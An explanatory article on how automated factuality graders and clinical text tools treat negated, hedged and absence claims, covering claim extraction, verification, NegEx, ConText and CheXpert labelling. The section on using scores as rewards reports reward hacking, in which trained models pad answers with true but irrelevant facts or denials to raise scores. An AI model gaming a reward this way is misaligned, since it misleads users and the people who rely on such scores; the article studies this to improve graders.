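# How Automated Factuality Graders Handle Negated, Uncertain and Absence Claims

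## Negative, uncertain and absence claims, and how a factuality grader works

An automated factuality grader is a program that scores how well a text's statements agree with evidence. It splits the text into claims, looks up evidence for each one, uses a language model to judge each claim against that evidence, and combines the judgements into a score. Researchers built the first graders to measure how often language models invent facts. Developers now also use the scores to train models, so a grader's mistakes can carry over into a model's behaviour. The early graders dealt with biographies, in which most sentences affirm something. Much useful writing instead says that something is not the case or is uncertain, and graders handle that kind of writing less well.

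### Four cases in one report

A short chest radiograph report might read: "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Cannot exclude pneumonia." A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air in the same space. The report does not mention heart size.

The first sentence is a positive claim. "No pneumothorax" is a negated claim, because it denies something with an explicit marker ("no", "not", "without"). "Cannot exclude pneumonia" is an uncertain claim, because it contains negative words but does not deny pneumonia. The text is silent on heart size, neither affirming nor denying anything about it. Silence is an omission when the text should have stated the fact, for example if the radiograph shows a plainly enlarged heart. It is not an omission to leave out heart size when the heart is normal and nobody asked about it.

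For *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 224,316 chest radiographs from Stanford Hospital, two radiologists marked each of 14 observations in 1,000 reports as confidently present, confidently absent, uncertainly present or not mentioned. The project's labelling software checks for phrases of doubt before it checks for negation, because a rule that takes "exclude" as a denial would otherwise turn "cannot exclude pneumothorax" into "no pneumothorax".

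Reports that deny a finding are harder to separate from reports that never mention it. In the label counts for CheXpert's training set, the positive, uncertain and negative shares of each observation add up to 100%, which leaves no room for reports that don't mention it. These appear to be counted as negative, a share that reaches 89% for pneumothorax. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, counted denials separately in some 220,000 reports from a Boston hospital. Pneumothorax was present in 4.1% of them, absent in 18.6%, uncertain in 0.4% and not mentioned in about three quarters. For pneumonia, uncertain reports (7.8%) outnumbered positive ones (6.9%). The figures are rough because two automatic tools produced them, mostly from the "impression", a short summary, so a finding described elsewhere in the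 report could count as unmentioned. Human labels have the same problem. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, re-examined a part of this collection that a radiologist had labelled by hand and found the line between "negative" and "unmentioned" vague.

An absence claim says that something does not exist, did not happen or was not found. "No trial has tested this drug in children" is an absence claim, and so is "the drug remains untested in children", which means the same thing without a negative marker. A radiologist who writes "no pneumothorax" is also denying something, but the radiologist has looked at the whole of one image, and nobody can look at the whole of medical research. One overlooked trial makes the claim about the drug false, while hardly any single document could show it to be true. The claim has to be supported by a search, and a systematic search of the trial registries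 supports it better than an hour with one database. The search doesn't change whether a trial exists, but its thoroughness determines whether a writer is justified in saying that none does.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a test of how language models answer such questions, includes this condition in its instructions. A model may certify a negative answer only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question, and evidence that is complete for a different entity or period does not count. For example, a full list of trials in adults cannot establish that there were no trials in children.

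### From text to score

A grader works in four steps. First, the claim extractor, usually a prompted language model, rewrites the text as a list of short statements that a checker can judge one at a time. The chest report should yield three statements: the patient has a small left pleural effusion, the patient has no pneumothorax, and pneumonia is possible. Second, the retrieval step collects evidence from an encyclopedia, a web search or, for clinical text, the patient's record. Third, the verifier, usually another language model, compares each claim with the evidence and assigns a label. Fourth, the aggregation step turns the labels into a score.

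The simplest score is factual precision, the share of extracted claims that the verifier judges supported. If the verifier accepts the claims that there is an effusion and no pneumothorax but rejects the hedged claim about pneumonia, the report scores two thirds. Heart size doesn't affect the score because the report doesn't mention it.

Some developers add a fifth step and use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a language model writes answers, a reward function scores each answer, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

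The design goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*. They asked language models for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages and had a model break each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. A retriever then picked five passages from the person's page, and a verifier answered "True or False?" for each fact. For a response $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

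$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a],$$

and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts that it did not decline to answer. With human annotators in place of the verifier, the ChatGPT of the time scored 58%.

FActScore counts two labels, "Supported" and "Not-supported", though human annotators could also set a fact aside as irrelevant to the prompt. "Not-supported" covers both facts that Wikipedia contradicts and facts that it doesn't cover. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from the search-based system PerplexityAI by hand and classed 23% as "page-level contradictions", often because Wikipedia lacked a fact that it should have mentioned if true. For example, they included the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* because neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other. Inferring from a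 missing mention that a claim is false is reasonable for a film credit but less safe for obscure people. When the researchers searched the whole web for 30 unsupported facts about rarely mentioned people, they found support for three.

Negative claims are difficult to confirm from a few passages, which is all that FActScore's verifier receives. To establish that an actor did not appear in a film, for example, a verifier needs the entire page. In a sample of 30 verifier errors, 70% came from retrieved passages that contained no direct evidence for or against the claim.

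Omissions also do not lower the score. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision. It covers her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei et al., 2024), checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE keeps FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged, but also rewrites each claim so that its pronouns and vague references are clear without context, and drops claims that look irrelevant to the question. *DeepFact* (2026) describes SAFE's verdicts as "supported" and "not supported", with "irrelevant" as a side category.

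Song and colleagues designed VeriScore for texts that mix checkable statements with other material. Its extractor is instructed to leave out opinions, advice and hypotheticals. VeriScore uses each remaining claim as a search query and gives the verifier the titles and snippets of up to ten results. In principle, the verifier can assign three labels. A claim is supported if the results support every part of it and contradict none. It is contradicted if a result contradicts some part and no result supports that part. It is inconclusive if some part is neither supported nor contradicted, or is both.

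Annotators applied these definitions to 320 claims and labelled 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged the last two labels into "unsupported". Of the 144 unsupported claims, the search had failed to settle 135 and only nine conflicted with the evidence, so an unsupported verdict from a grader of this type is weak evidence that a claim is wrong.

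VeriScore also takes over from SAFE a score that gives some credit for length. If $S$ of a response's $n$ claims have support, then

$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K},$$

where $K$ is the median number of claims that models make in answer to that kind of prompt; the score is zero when $S$ is zero. With two of three claims supported and $K$ at four, the chest report would have a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1/2 and a score of about 0.57. This "recall" counts supported claims without asking what they are about. Any true sentence would fill the gap as well as one on heart size.

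The design has since become standard for long texts, and a grader can report the three labels separately. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) did so in *LLMpedia* for encyclopedia articles that a language model, GPT-5 mini, had written from memory. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and was insufficient for 30.5%. A grader with two labels would have reported that nearly a third of the claims failed, and readers could have taken them all for errors. Fact-verification research calls the insufficient-evidence class "not enough information". *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) defines it as evidence that does not establish the claim either way.

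### Closed-world and open-world readings

Database researchers had to decide how to treat facts missing from a source long before anyone graded language models. Under a closed-world reading, anything the source doesn't mention is false, while under an open-world reading it is unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses a company's employee database to show where the closed-world reading works. The company knows whom it employs, so a person missing from the database does not work there. To support the open-world reading, the paper uses a small knowledge base that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland but omits her French citizenship. A closed-world system asked whether she was French wrongly answers "no", while an open-world system answers "unknown". But a strictly open-world system can never answer "no", so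 neither reading works as a general rule.

The same two terms have a second meaning in work on verifiers. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, call a verifier closed-world if it accepts a claim only when the evidence supports every part of it, and open-world if it rejects a claim only when the evidence contradicts it. For a positive claim on which the source is silent, the two closed-world senses lead to the same practical result. For a negated claim they conflict, as a record with nothing on heart size shows:

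| Treatment of the silent record | "The heart is enlarged" | "The heart is not enlarged" |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world reading (databases) | False | True |
| Open-world reading (databases) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Closed-world rule (verifiers) | Reject | Reject |
| Open-world rule (verifiers) | Accept | Accept |

The term "closed-world reading" is best kept for databases, because a closed-world database treats a missing fact as false, while a verifier that demands positive support would not accept that denial without evidence. In practice, a verifier may not strictly follow either rule. When Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Flash check scientific claims without telling it which rule to apply, its decisions fell between the two.

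### The score as a reward

Once the score becomes a reward, these choices affect what a model writes. The usual training objective, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out, is to maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and the second term is a penalty that grows as the model $\pi_\theta$ moves away from a reference model. The penalty limits how far the model can drift. It does nothing to correct a reward that pays for the wrong thing.

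Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore's counts in this way at Meta. Rewarding factual precision alone led to short answers, since one safe fact scores as well as fifty. Rewarding the amount of detail as well gave the model another way to score highly without a good answer. In an early experiment, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that specific details about his work were "not readily available", then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The response scored high on both precision and detail because the model followed an absence claim with padding, which is true but unneeded statements that raise the score, instead of answering the question.

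Chen and colleagues added a term for relevance, but such a term does not always have enough weight. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a similar reward and finds that, for every method that writes at length, about two fifths of the long answers contain true but irrelevant claims. The reward rose with the number of such claims. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), on a clinical model whose reward includes checks on single claims, similarly warns that simple versions of such a reward invite hacking.

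A model could easily pad its output with denials such as "no fracture", because most patients do not have most conditions. If the verifier accepts that denial when the record doesn't mention fractures, the model can raise its score by adding more like it. If the verifier rejects it, the model scores higher by leaving such denials out, even when they are true and useful.

The remedy depends on which step fails. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes five false claims that a model acting as judge concluded were refuted in its reasoning but then marked "supported" in its verdict. Two of the five had negative wording, such as "is incapable of". Better retrieval would not have fixed these errors, and a better verifier cannot fix the error when the extractor has dropped or reworded a claim. Assessing how a grader handles positive, negated and uncertain claims, as well as silence,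 therefore requires identifying which step goes wrong and what a model gains from the error when it trains on the score.

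## What claim extraction does to negated and hedged sentences

Later steps in a grader can rarely repair the claim extractor's mistakes, because the verifier usually receives the extracted claim and the evidence without the original sentence. Extractors shorten sentences so that each claim carries one piece of information. A true affirmative sentence usually stays true when shortened, but shortening a true denial or a sentence that expresses doubt can produce a false claim.

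### Why a shorter denial is a stronger denial

"There is a large pleural effusion" entails "There is a pleural effusion", because every large effusion is an effusion. An extractor that drops "large" loses detail but introduces no error. "There is no large pleural effusion" behaves differently. If the patient has a small effusion, that sentence is true, while the shortened version, "There is no pleural effusion", is false. With $L(x)$ for "$x$ is a large effusion" and $E(x)$ for "$x$ is an effusion", the valid inferences are

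$$\exists x\,L(x) \Rightarrow \exists x\,E(x), \qquad \neg\exists x\,E(x) \Rightarrow \neg\exists x\,L(x).$$

Dropping "large" from a positive sentence leaves a weaker claim, but dropping it from a negated sentence leaves a stronger claim that the writer never made.

Suppose a patient's record describes a small effusion and a model correctly writes "no large effusion". If the extractor shortens this to "no effusion", the verifier correctly rejects the claim, and the model loses credit for a true statement because of the extractor's error.

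Removing a modifier of place, time or degree from a negated sentence can also produce a claim that the sentence does not entail. "No fracture in the left hip" does not entail "no fracture", and "no fever since Tuesday" does not entail that the patient never had a fever. Similarly, a trial result of "no significant difference" between two drugs does not entail that there is no difference.

Splitting a positive sentence into separate claims allows partial credit. If a text reports a large effusion and the effusion is in fact small, the extractor yields one true claim (there is an effusion) and one false claim (it is large), and the score reflects that the text was half right. "No large effusion" denies that an effusion is both present and large, so the extractor has to keep it as a single claim.

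### Shared cues, "no evidence" and doubt

An extractor can safely split "no fever, chills or cough", because denying a list of alternatives is the same as denying each of them:

$$\neg(F \lor C \lor K) \equiv \neg F \land \neg C \land \neg K.$$

When an extractor splits a list such as "no fever, chills or cough", it must repeat the "no" for every item. Otherwise the claims become "no fever", "chills" and "cough", and the last two assert symptoms that the writer denied. The opposite mistake turns "no fever, but a cough for three days" into "no cough". To avoid both, the extractor has to work out which words the "no" applies to, and clinical software has long had rules for this. Some denials cannot be split at all. For example, "no fever together with a rash" rules out only the combination, so the patient may still have one of the two.

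*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related error in a grader that checks hospital summaries against patients' records. One summary listed four kinds of test, including an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), and stated that they showed no evidence of three conditions, including orbital cellulitis (an infection around the eye). The summary did not specify which test ruled out which condition, so twelve pairings were possible. One extracted claim was "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis." This is literally true but gives a doctor no useful information, because a heart scan cannot show an eye infection. If the finding had been positive, the same mispairing would have produced an obviously absurd claim.

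The error gets worse if an extractor also shortens "no evidence of X" to "not X". A statement about what a test or search found then becomes a statement about the patient or the world. How much this matters depends on how completely the evidence covers the question. If an image shows the whole bone clearly, turning "no evidence of fracture" into "no fracture" loses little. But "there is no evidence that the drug harms the fetus" may only mean that nobody has studied the question, in which case "the drug does not harm the fetus" is unfounded.

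Dropping a hedge can cause grading errors even in positive sentences. A report of a "large effusion" still supports the claim "effusion", but a report of "possible pneumonia" doesn't support the stronger claim "pneumonia". If the record also describes the pneumonia as possible, a strict verifier rejects the extracted claim, and the text loses credit even though its original wording matched the record. If the record confirms pneumonia, the verifier accepts the claim, and the grader can no longer distinguish a hedged statement from a certain one. Dropping a hedge also changes the meaning of a denial, since "no definite fracture" allows for a suspected fracture that "no fracture" rules out.

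### What the extraction prompts contain

The rules and worked examples in an extractor's prompt are the main protection against these errors. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) includes the full prompts for Claimify, a Microsoft Research extractor that uses a model in each of its three stages. The selection stage discards sentences with nothing to check and removes opinion and speculation from the rest. The disambiguation stage discards any sentence that is still ambiguous in context. The decomposition stage then writes claims from the remaining sentences.

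The decomposition prompt has one explicitly negated example, about sustainability leaders such as "Jane" who "do not work directly for a corporation". The expected output keeps "directly" in "Jane does not work directly for a corporation", but drops "powerful" and "significantly" from a positive statement about her organisation's partnerships. Both choices are logically right, but no rule in the prompt explains the difference, so a model has to infer it from one example. Another example in the prompt adds missing context to "Other agencies decreased their deficit" and mistakenly turns it into a claim that they increased it.

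Claimify usually removes hedged statements rather than rewriting them as certain. Its prompt lists "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" among the sentences with nothing to verify. The selection stage also cut a forecast that threatened organisms "may not survive much longer without conservation efforts", but kept the part of the sentence about the threats. Uncertainty attributed to a named or described person can remain, since the prompt leaves a sentence about economists' differing predictions unchanged. Following that pattern, Claimify might remove "possible pneumonia" from a report but keep "the radiologist suspects pneumonia".

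Extraction can also discard absence claims. One selection rule treats a sentence about a lack of information, such as a statement that a dataset has nothing on some subject, as containing no verifiable proposition. A model that applies this rule broadly will discard "the literature contains no trials in children", which has much the same form, although the rule makes sense for a chatbot's remarks about its own failed search. The disambiguation stage can also remove denials by accident. It rejected a whole sentence about solar power, partly because "10 years from now" had no clear starting date, and so removed the statement that solar power emits no greenhouse gas or air pollution.

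VeriScore also leaves out hypotheticals. But according to Metropolitansky and Larson, SAFE has no instructions for sentences without a factual claim, and neither does DnD, an extractor that splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt.

The clinical prompts give less guidance on negation than Claimify's, although clinical notes contain many negations. The prompt that Chung and colleagues used defines a claim as a single assertion, which may be "a hypothesis posed by the text", and requires the full context of each claim. This definition allows hedged statements, but the prompt has no rule for keeping the hedge or handling negation. Its only extraction example is a positive sentence about Einstein's Nobel Prize.

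*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) reprints a prompt from FactEHR, an earlier dataset for checking facts in clinical notes. Both examples in the prompt are positive sentences. One splits "There is a dense consolidation in the left lower lobe" (a consolidation is an area of lung filled with fluid or other material) into five facts, beginning with "There is a consolidation" and "The consolidation is dense". A model that copied this pattern for "There is *no* dense consolidation in the left lower lobe" would start with "There is no consolidation", which does not follow, and might continue with "The consolidation is not dense", which presupposes a consolidation. Even the split of the positive sentence contains an error, because its last fact places the consolidation in "the lower portion of the left lobe", but the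 left lung has two lobes and the sentence means the lower one.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer pipeline that generates test questions from patients' notes and scores the answers fact by fact. Its condensed prompts specify the "shortest unambiguous form" for each claim and show no rule on negation. When an answer is split into facts, one fact records that a test took place on a certain date, and the other facts about that test must omit the date. This is harmless for a positive finding, because if a scan on 30 May showed an effusion, the patient had an effusion at some time. But "no effusion on 30 May" becomes "no effusion", which an earlier or later scan may contradict. A keyword search that the pipeline uses to locate facts in the notes also ignores "no", "not" and "without", so it searches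 for "no effusion" and "effusion" in the same way, and a language model then has to distinguish them.

### Measured quality of extraction

Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. Their first measure, entailment, is the share of claims that must be true if the source text is true. Dropping a modifier or a hedge would lower this share. They also measured coverage, which here means how much of the checkable content the claims capture, not coverage of evidence.

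| Extractor | Claims that the source entails | Checkable elements captured | Sentences with nothing to check that the extractor left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 97.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 2.7% |

Claimify handled 87.9% of individual elements correctly, either capturing them or rightly leaving them out. VeriScore was as faithful as Claimify but missed more than 40% of the checkable elements. SAFE and DnD extracted claims from nearly every sentence, including over 93% of those that human annotators had judged to contain only uncheckable material, such as opinion, advice or speculation.

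The 99% entailment figures do not show that extractors preserve the meaning of negated claims, because the paper reports one overall figure for each extractor and none for negated or hedged claims alone. If 3% of the claims were negated and the extractor distorted a third of those, overall entailment could still be 99%. The figures also have a margin of error because a language model judged entailment. When the researchers checked 80 of its decisions by hand, they found three claims (almost 4%) that it had wrongly judged to be entailed.

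The paper's evaluation only partly covers absence claims. Under its annotation guidelines, a sentence such as "The search results did not find any indication of X" contains no verifiable claim, so an extractor that drops it is scored as correct. The paper's check for missing context also fits positive claims better than negated ones. It compares each claim with a version that includes all the relevant context, and requires the longer version to entail the shorter. "An effusion in the left lung" entails "an effusion", but "no effusion in the left lung" does not entail "no effusion", so the requirement fails for an ordinary negated claim.

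Two graders are named VeriFact. Chung and colleagues presented a clinical one in January 2025, and *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2025) presented a general-domain one that repairs the claims SAFE extracts. Four annotators first examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 prompts. They found that 12.68% were incomplete, and that 51% of the incomplete claims had lost a condition. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 facts per answer and missed 1.24.

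In one example, a text discusses what would happen to the price of gold if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, and the extractor kept only the statement that the price could drop by 20–50% or more. Removing the condition makes the claim stronger, just as removing "large" from a denial does. The sentence contains no negative word, so checking for "no" and "not" would miss this kind of error.

The May 2025 grader uses three language models to flag incomplete or missing facts, then rewrites or adds claims. This reduced incomplete facts by 19.2% compared with the best alternative and missing facts by 37%. Restoring lost context is also the right fix for "no large effusion", but the named error types cover ambiguous terms, missing comparisons and omitted conditions, not negation. The annotation study therefore gives no error rate for negated claims either.

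*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, August 2026) keeps modifiers attached from the start by storing a complex statement as a base fact with qualifiers. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" carries one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion of overseas departments. Dropping the exclusion would make the claim false, so shortening even a positive sentence can be unsafe when it contains an exact figure. The verifier checks the base fact and its qualifiers together. If the combination fails, it marks the faulty parts, and the remaining parts still earn credit.

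This design solves only part of the problem with negated claims. "No large effusion" could become the base fact "the patient has no effusion" with the qualifier "size: large", which preserves the meaning as long as the verifier reads the two together. But if the patient does have a large effusion, the denial is false, and a verifier that marks only the base fact as wrong would still give the text half credit for "large". With all five language models tested, TriQua's scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT were closer to human scores than those of VeriScore and another grader, and its average error was roughly 4–10% lower than VeriScore's. Biographies mostly contain affirmative claims, so they barely test how the format handles negation.

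A grader can also protect a denial by leaving the sentence whole. Chung and colleagues compared whole sentences with short claims, using summaries that a language model had written from the records of 100 patients. With whole sentences, the best version of their grader agreed with the clinicians' consensus 92.7% of the time, against 88.8% with short claims. Clinicians agreed with one another more often on short claims (88.5%) than on sentences (84.7%), probably because a sentence gets only one label even when part of it is right and part wrong. A whole sentence keeps "no" together with everything it applies to, but the grader's better result on sentences may instead come from the evidence it retrieved. In that setting the evidence was also whole sentences, which held about 2.2 times as much information as the same number of short claims.

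Neither figure measures whether extraction preserved the meaning, because the clinicians labelled the extracted claims without seeing the summaries they came from. If the extractor had turned "no large effusion" into "no effusion", the clinicians and the grader could both have rejected the false claim, and the study would have counted this as agreement. The study did check whether each claim was a complete, specific statement. In summaries written by doctors, 19.8% of the sentences failed this check, some of them because the doctor had expressed uncertainty as a question. Among short claims, which a language model had rephrased, 0.4% failed. The check did not cover whether the rephrased claims kept the doctor's uncertainty.

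The clinical grader extracts facts from the patient's record in the same way, and the verifier has to treat them as true. If "no large effusion" in the record becomes "no effusion", a model that correctly reports a small effusion will appear to contradict the record.

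## How clinical text processing labels negated and uncertain findings

Hospitals needed software that recognises negated findings long before anyone graded language models. A researcher who searched old notes for "pneumonia" to find patients for a study would also get patients whose doctors had considered pneumonia and ruled it out. Ordinary search software could not filter these patients out because it usually left "no" and "not" out of its index as too common to be useful.

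Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, measured how often doctors negated clinical observations in 42,160 reports dictated at a Pittsburgh medical centre in July 2000. Depending on the type of report, their program marked between 39% and 83% of the observations as absent. It marked fracture as absent in 95% of mentions, pneumothorax in 98% and pneumonia in about 75%, so a search for "pneumonia" would have returned mostly denials. Seven phrases accounted for 90% of the negations, and "no" alone for about half, so a simple program had a good chance of detecting them.

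### NegEx

The program was NegEx, which Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, had tested earlier. It uses no grammar and no machine learning. It deletes the punctuation from a sentence and marks each finding or disease that appears in a medical vocabulary, preferring the longest match. Then it searches for phrases from three lists:

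- false triggers, such as "gram negative" (a type of bacterium) and "not ruled out", which contain a negative word but don't deny a finding, and which NegEx sets aside;
- phrases that deny a finding after them, such as "no", "denies" and "no evidence of";
- phrases that deny a finding before them, such as "unlikely".

NegEx labels a finding as negated if at most five words separate it from a negation phrase. This five-word window is the phrase's scope. Every other finding keeps the default label, "not negated".

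In the sentence "Extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema", NegEx correctly labels cyanosis (a bluish tint of the skin) and edema (swelling) as negated. Cyanosis directly follows "no", while three words separate "no" from edema. NegEx does not label clubbing (a thickening of the fingertips), apparently because it was not in the vocabulary.

In "no cyanosis and positive edema", three words again stand between "no" and edema, so NegEx labels edema as negated although the doctor found it. The window that lets "no" apply to later items in a list also extends past the word "positive". Ending the scope at every "and" would fix this error, but chills would then no longer be labeled as negated in "no fever and chills". A wider window would catch the last items of long lists, which NegEx misses, but it would also cause more errors like the one with edema.

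Three physicians labelled 1,235 findings in 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. Half of the sentences contained one of NegEx's trigger phrases. In that half, NegEx had a precision of 84.5% (the share of its "negated" labels that were right) and a recall of 82.4% (the share of negated findings it caught). Over all 1,000 sentences, recall was 77.8%, because 19 more negated findings used wording that was not on its lists. The hospital's previous program labelled every finding between a trigger phrase and the end of the sentence as negated. In the half with trigger phrases, its recall was higher than NegEx's (88.3%) but its precision was lower (68.4%).

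NegEx made some of its errors by marking uncertain findings as negated. Its list of negation terms included "versus", as in "pneumonia versus bronchitis", and all 16 findings it negated because of that word were errors. Without "versus", precision would have been 89%. "Not" was right in only 58% of cases, because its scope depends on meaning as well as distance. For example, it negates the infection in "We did not detect an infection", but "We did not treat the infection" implies that there was one. The physicians also judged 164 findings, about 13%, to be ambiguous. NegEx had no label for these, and the evaluation grouped them with the findings that were present.

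### Time, doubt and other people

Clinical notes also mention findings that are in the past, hypothetical or about a relative. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extends NegEx to record whether each finding is negated, when it occurs and who has it. By default, a finding is treated as affirmed, recent and the patient's own, but trigger phrases can change each of these values. In "Patient should return if she develops fever", the fever is hypothetical, and in "The patient's father has a history of CHF", the heart failure is the father's.

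ConText extends a trigger's scope to the end of the sentence unless a termination term ends it earlier. In "She denies headache but complains of dizziness", "but" ends the scope of "denies", so ConText still labels dizziness as affirmed.

On 90 emergency department reports with 1,620 findings, ConText reached 97% precision and 97% recall for negation. It found 82.5% of the hypothetical conditions and 67% of the historical ones, which were harder partly because "history" can refer to years or to a few days. It also recognised four of the eight conditions that belonged to someone other than the patient, but eight cases are too few to support a conclusion.

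A Dutch version had the same weakness. In *ContextD*, Afzal, Pons and colleagues (2014) tested it on four types of clinical document and reported F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Negation scored between 87% and 93%, historical conditions between 26% and 54%, and hypothetical ones between 13% and 44%.

The 2010 i2b2/VA challenge, a competition in processing hospital notes, put such distinctions into a single set of classes. For each medical problem in a note, a system had to choose one assertion status:

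- present;
- absent;
- possible;
- conditional, for a problem that occurs only in certain circumstances, such as breathlessness on exertion;
- hypothetical;
- associated with someone other than the patient.

Unlike NegEx and ConText, this scheme has a class for doubt. But it uses a single label, so for a sentence such as "her father never had diabetes", it cannot record both the denial and the fact that the sentence is about someone else. ConText records these as separate values.

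Annotation projects also disagree about what counts as a denial. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, compared the i2b2/VA rules with those of three other collections. The i2b2/VA annotators recorded what the writer meant, so they counted "afebrile" as an absent fever, whereas the other projects required a separate cue such as "no". Single words and abbreviations with a built-in negation made up 8.3% of the negated problems in the i2b2/VA data, and a program that looks only for separate cues will miss them. Elkin, Brown and colleagues (2005), in *A controlled trial of automated classification of negation from clinical notes*, found that many of the denials their program missed were such words, for example "nontender".

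### Marking the scope itself

NegEx and its successors start from a list of medical terms. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) instead annotates words that express negation or uncertainty, whatever the sentence is about. It contains more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and scientific abstracts. Two linguists marked each cue and its scope, meaning the words it applies to, and a third resolved their disagreements. They marked the shortest possible cue and the longest possible scope. In "Mildly hyperinflated lungs without focal opacity", the cue is "without" and the scope is "without focal opacity". "Cannot be excluded" counts as a cue for uncertainty.

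Some scopes are ambiguous even to an expert. "There is no primary impairment of glucocorticoid metabolism in the asthmatics" can mean that the patients have no impairment, or that they have one that is not primary. Context rarely resolves this ambiguity, so the annotators chose the wider scope by convention. The safe choice for a claim extractor is to leave such a sentence whole.

The two linguists agreed on the exact scope of a negation at a rate of 76% in radiology reports, 92% in abstracts and 71% in full papers. For the scope of uncertainty, their rates were 82%, 77% and 63%. An automatic scope detector that scores far above these figures may have learned one project's conventions rather than become better at interpreting the sentences.

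### NegBio and the CheXpert labeller

Grammar is a better guide to scope than counting words. *NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) uses a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. In "Lungs are clear of acute infiltrates or pleural effusion", the parser links both findings to "clear", however many words come between them, and one of NegBio's rules marks findings linked to "clear of" as negated. NegBio also has rules for uncertain findings.

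Peng and colleagues first measured how much negation detection improves a search for positive findings. On a held-out 20% of a public collection of chest reports, a program that ignored negation and doubt had a precision of 13.8%. Adding NegEx raised this to 77.2%, and adding NegBio instead raised it to 89.8%. On 900 reports from another hospital, for which nobody had adjusted the rules, the respective figures were 72.3%, 82.8% and 94.4%. The 13.8% baseline was unusually low, largely because of errors on pneumothorax and consolidation, so the second set of reports gives a fairer idea of the gain.

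NegBio failed on "Findings cannot exclude increasing pleural effusions" because it had no rule for that double negative. It also depends on a parser that did poorly on the verbless phrases radiologists often write, such as "no typical findings of pulmonary edema".

Irvin and colleagues built the CheXpert labeller on NegBio and had it check for uncertainty before negation, so that it labels "cannot exclude" as uncertain rather than negative. The labeller classifies each mention of a finding, then combines the mentions into one value for the whole report. One positive mention makes the finding positive. If there is none, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain. If every mention is negated, the finding is negative, and if the report never mentions it, the labeller leaves a blank. Combining mentions loses some detail. For example, a report with "small left effusion" and "no right effusion" is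 labelled positive for effusion, without recording which side is affected.

The four values are rarely all used, because a program that learns to read X-rays usually needs a yes or a no for each finding. Irvin and colleagues compared training with the uncertain labels left out, counted as negative, counted as positive, replaced with a model's predictions, or kept as a separate class. No method was best for every finding. Counting uncertain labels as positive worked best for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), while keeping them as a separate class worked best for an enlarged heart. Blanks appear to count as negative.

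Researchers who use the labeller to score a computer-written report against a radiologist's often reduce the labels to two values in a similar way. Positive becomes 1, negative and blank become 0, and uncertain becomes either 1 or 0. "Possible pneumonia" therefore counts the same as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", depending on that choice. "No pneumothorax" always counts the same as not mentioning pneumothorax, so the score cannot penalise a report for adding that denial when the radiologist did not mention pneumothorax, or for omitting it when the radiologist included it.

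### The same program on different documents

NegEx's original figures describe one kind of document at one hospital. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* (Skeppstedt, 2011) cites an evaluation on pathology reports in which precision ranged from 19% to 84%, depending on the section. Elkin and colleagues also found large differences between sections. Their program, which labels each concept as positive, negative or uncertain, detected 97.2% of the negated concepts in 41 medical evaluations. It detected 98% in the abdominal exam section, where doctors list what they did not find, but only 65% in the section on problems and diagnoses.

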